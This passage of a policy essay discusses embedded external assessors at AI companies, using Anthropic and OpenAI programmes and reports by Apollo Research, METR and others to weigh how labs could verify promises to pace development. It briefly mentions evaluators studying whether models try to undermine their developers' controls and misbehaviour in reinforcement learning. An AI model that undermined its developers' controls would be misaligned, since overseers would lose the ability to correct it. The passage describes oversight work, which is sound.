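Even a lawful agreement would be fragile if each company suspected the others of cheating. An embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside a company with access to its records and staff, could give rivals a reason to trust that the company is keeping to the agreement.

Suppose Anthropic promises not to use a new model for capabilities research for 14 days. An assessor could check the access records, ask researchers what they were running, and look for large training jobs run under other names. The assessor would publish whether Anthropic had kept the promise and which records were unavailable. OpenAI could read the result without seeing Anthropic's methods. The companies would not have to exchange plans, which should reduce the antitrust risk.

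Tests of finished models can't detect a secret training run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident either, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for assessors to track: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last would be particularly useful for detecting a secret run.

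OpenAI's first programme, announced on November 16, has a narrower purpose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. These projects could reveal unsafe models, but their stated subjects do not include checking whether OpenAI keeps to a limit on development.

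Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not provide the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Safety researchers say much the same in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that, so readers will know where evidence is missing.

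Anthropic's arrangement has shown how hard full disclosure is. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to train models would defeat the purpose of pacing. But a rival then has to trust METR's judgement, which is easier when METR is confirming a simple fact, such as whether a training run has started, than when it is assessing whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

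Verification would also have to cover every close competitor, because one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match its rivals' safeguards. This is a practical reason to require embedded evaluators by law, as Amodei has proposed.
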